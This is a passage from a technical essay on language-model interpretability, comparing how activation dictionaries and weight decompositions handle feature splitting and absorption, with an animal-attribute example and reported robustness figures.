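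Splitting remained a problem. Some later latents depended on a general direction for which the dictionary had no latent. For example, a latent that responds to animals might need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others, where one connection to "animal" would do. The penalty favored learning an "animal" latent, because one connection incurs a smaller penalty than hundreds, but this evidently wasn't enough. The proposed remedies were Matryoshka training and supernodes.

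### When the model uses both levels

Some researchers doubt that any dictionary of this kind can give one right count. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness. "Elephant" is then a particular combination of attributes. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants and read the "elephant" direction, while others process size in general, for buildings as well as animals, and read the "size" direction.

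The activation equals both the sum of its animals and the sum of its attributes. A dictionary can't use both sets at full strength, because the reconstruction would be twice as large as the activation. It can use both at half strength, but then every target receives half its input from each set. The table gives the number of edges over a whole body of text, ignoring small overlaps between animals.

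| Latents in the dictionary | Edges to a target that reads "elephant" | Edges to a target that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | up to 1,000 |
| Attributes | up to 50 | 1 |
| Both at half strength | up to 51 | up to 1,001 |

Each of the first two dictionaries makes one computation look simple and the other very complicated, although the model performs both with a single direction.

One reply is that a model like this has no concept of an elephant apart from the attributes. It couldn't distinguish a small, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. To distinguish them, it would need a separate label direction for each animal, and a dictionary of labels and attributes could then reconstruct everything without counting anything twice. The child in the absorption proof has its own direction in the same way, and the grouping procedure works there.

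The defenders answered that labels don't remove the problem. A target that reads an animal's label together with all its typical attributes could have up to 51 edges in a dictionary of labels and attributes. They also pointed out that the model's later layers respond to the "elephant" direction whatever we call it.

Another reply proposes replacing the fixed dictionary with the shortest description of each input. A very cute rabbit would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute", which is shorter than a list of attributes or a mixture of animals. Nobody in the exchange had a method for finding such descriptions. By the same reasoning, it may be better to choose groups separately for each target when counting edges, since a grouping that simplifies the inputs to "size" can split the single input to "elephant" into several.

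Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the related claim that decomposing activations at one place in a model tends to find features of the activations, which may not be the features the model computes with. A reader objected that the argument was not conclusive, and the objection was accepted in reply. The animal example is invented, and how often real models use two overlapping descriptions is an empirical question.

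### Decomposing the weights instead

If the trouble comes from decomposing activations, an alternative is to decompose the model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read from one direction and write to one direction. The subcomponents must add up to the original matrix, apart from a small correction term. A separate network estimates which subcomponents the model needs on a given token, and training keeps the number needed low. The model needed an average of 205 per token.

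They argue that this method shouldn't split features. Training requires that the model's output stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is wholly or partly removed. Suppose the decomposition replaced one general mechanism with many specialised copies and marked only one copy as needed on each token. Some removals would leave the other copies active, and the sum of their outputs would be much too large.

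The evidence comes from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, on which Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of latents in use in transcoders grew almost in proportion to width. They saw the same pattern in several toy models and another small language model. An edge count based on subcomponents would therefore depend much less on the width the researcher chose.

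But the requirement holds only approximately. When an optimiser spent 20 steps looking for the most harmful combination of removals, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83. It rose to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard complete robustness as desirable, but their argument against splitting is only as strong as the robustness that training achieves. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed also raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

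Their test concerns splitting, and the argument doesn't carry over to absorption in its simplest form. Take a weight matrix that copies a parent feature $f_1$ and a child feature $f_2$. It has a clean decomposition and an absorbed one:

$$f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top = f_1 (f_1 - f_2)^\top + (f_1 + f_2) f_2^\top$$

In each term, the subcomponent reads the direction on the right and writes the one on the left. On a child input, $f_1 + f_2$, the absorbed parent's subcomponent reads exactly zero. Removing any part of it changes nothing, so it passes the test, and the model needs only one subcomponent on this input instead of the two in the clean decomposition. Training for few subcomponents would then favour absorption, much as it does in an SAE.

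The cancellation is exact only when both features have the same strength. If the parent's strength is 0.9 and the child's is 1, the parent's subcomponent contributes −0.1, and removing it changes the output slightly. Such differences in strength may prevent absorption or may only make it partial. Running the first-letter test on subcomponents would help show which.
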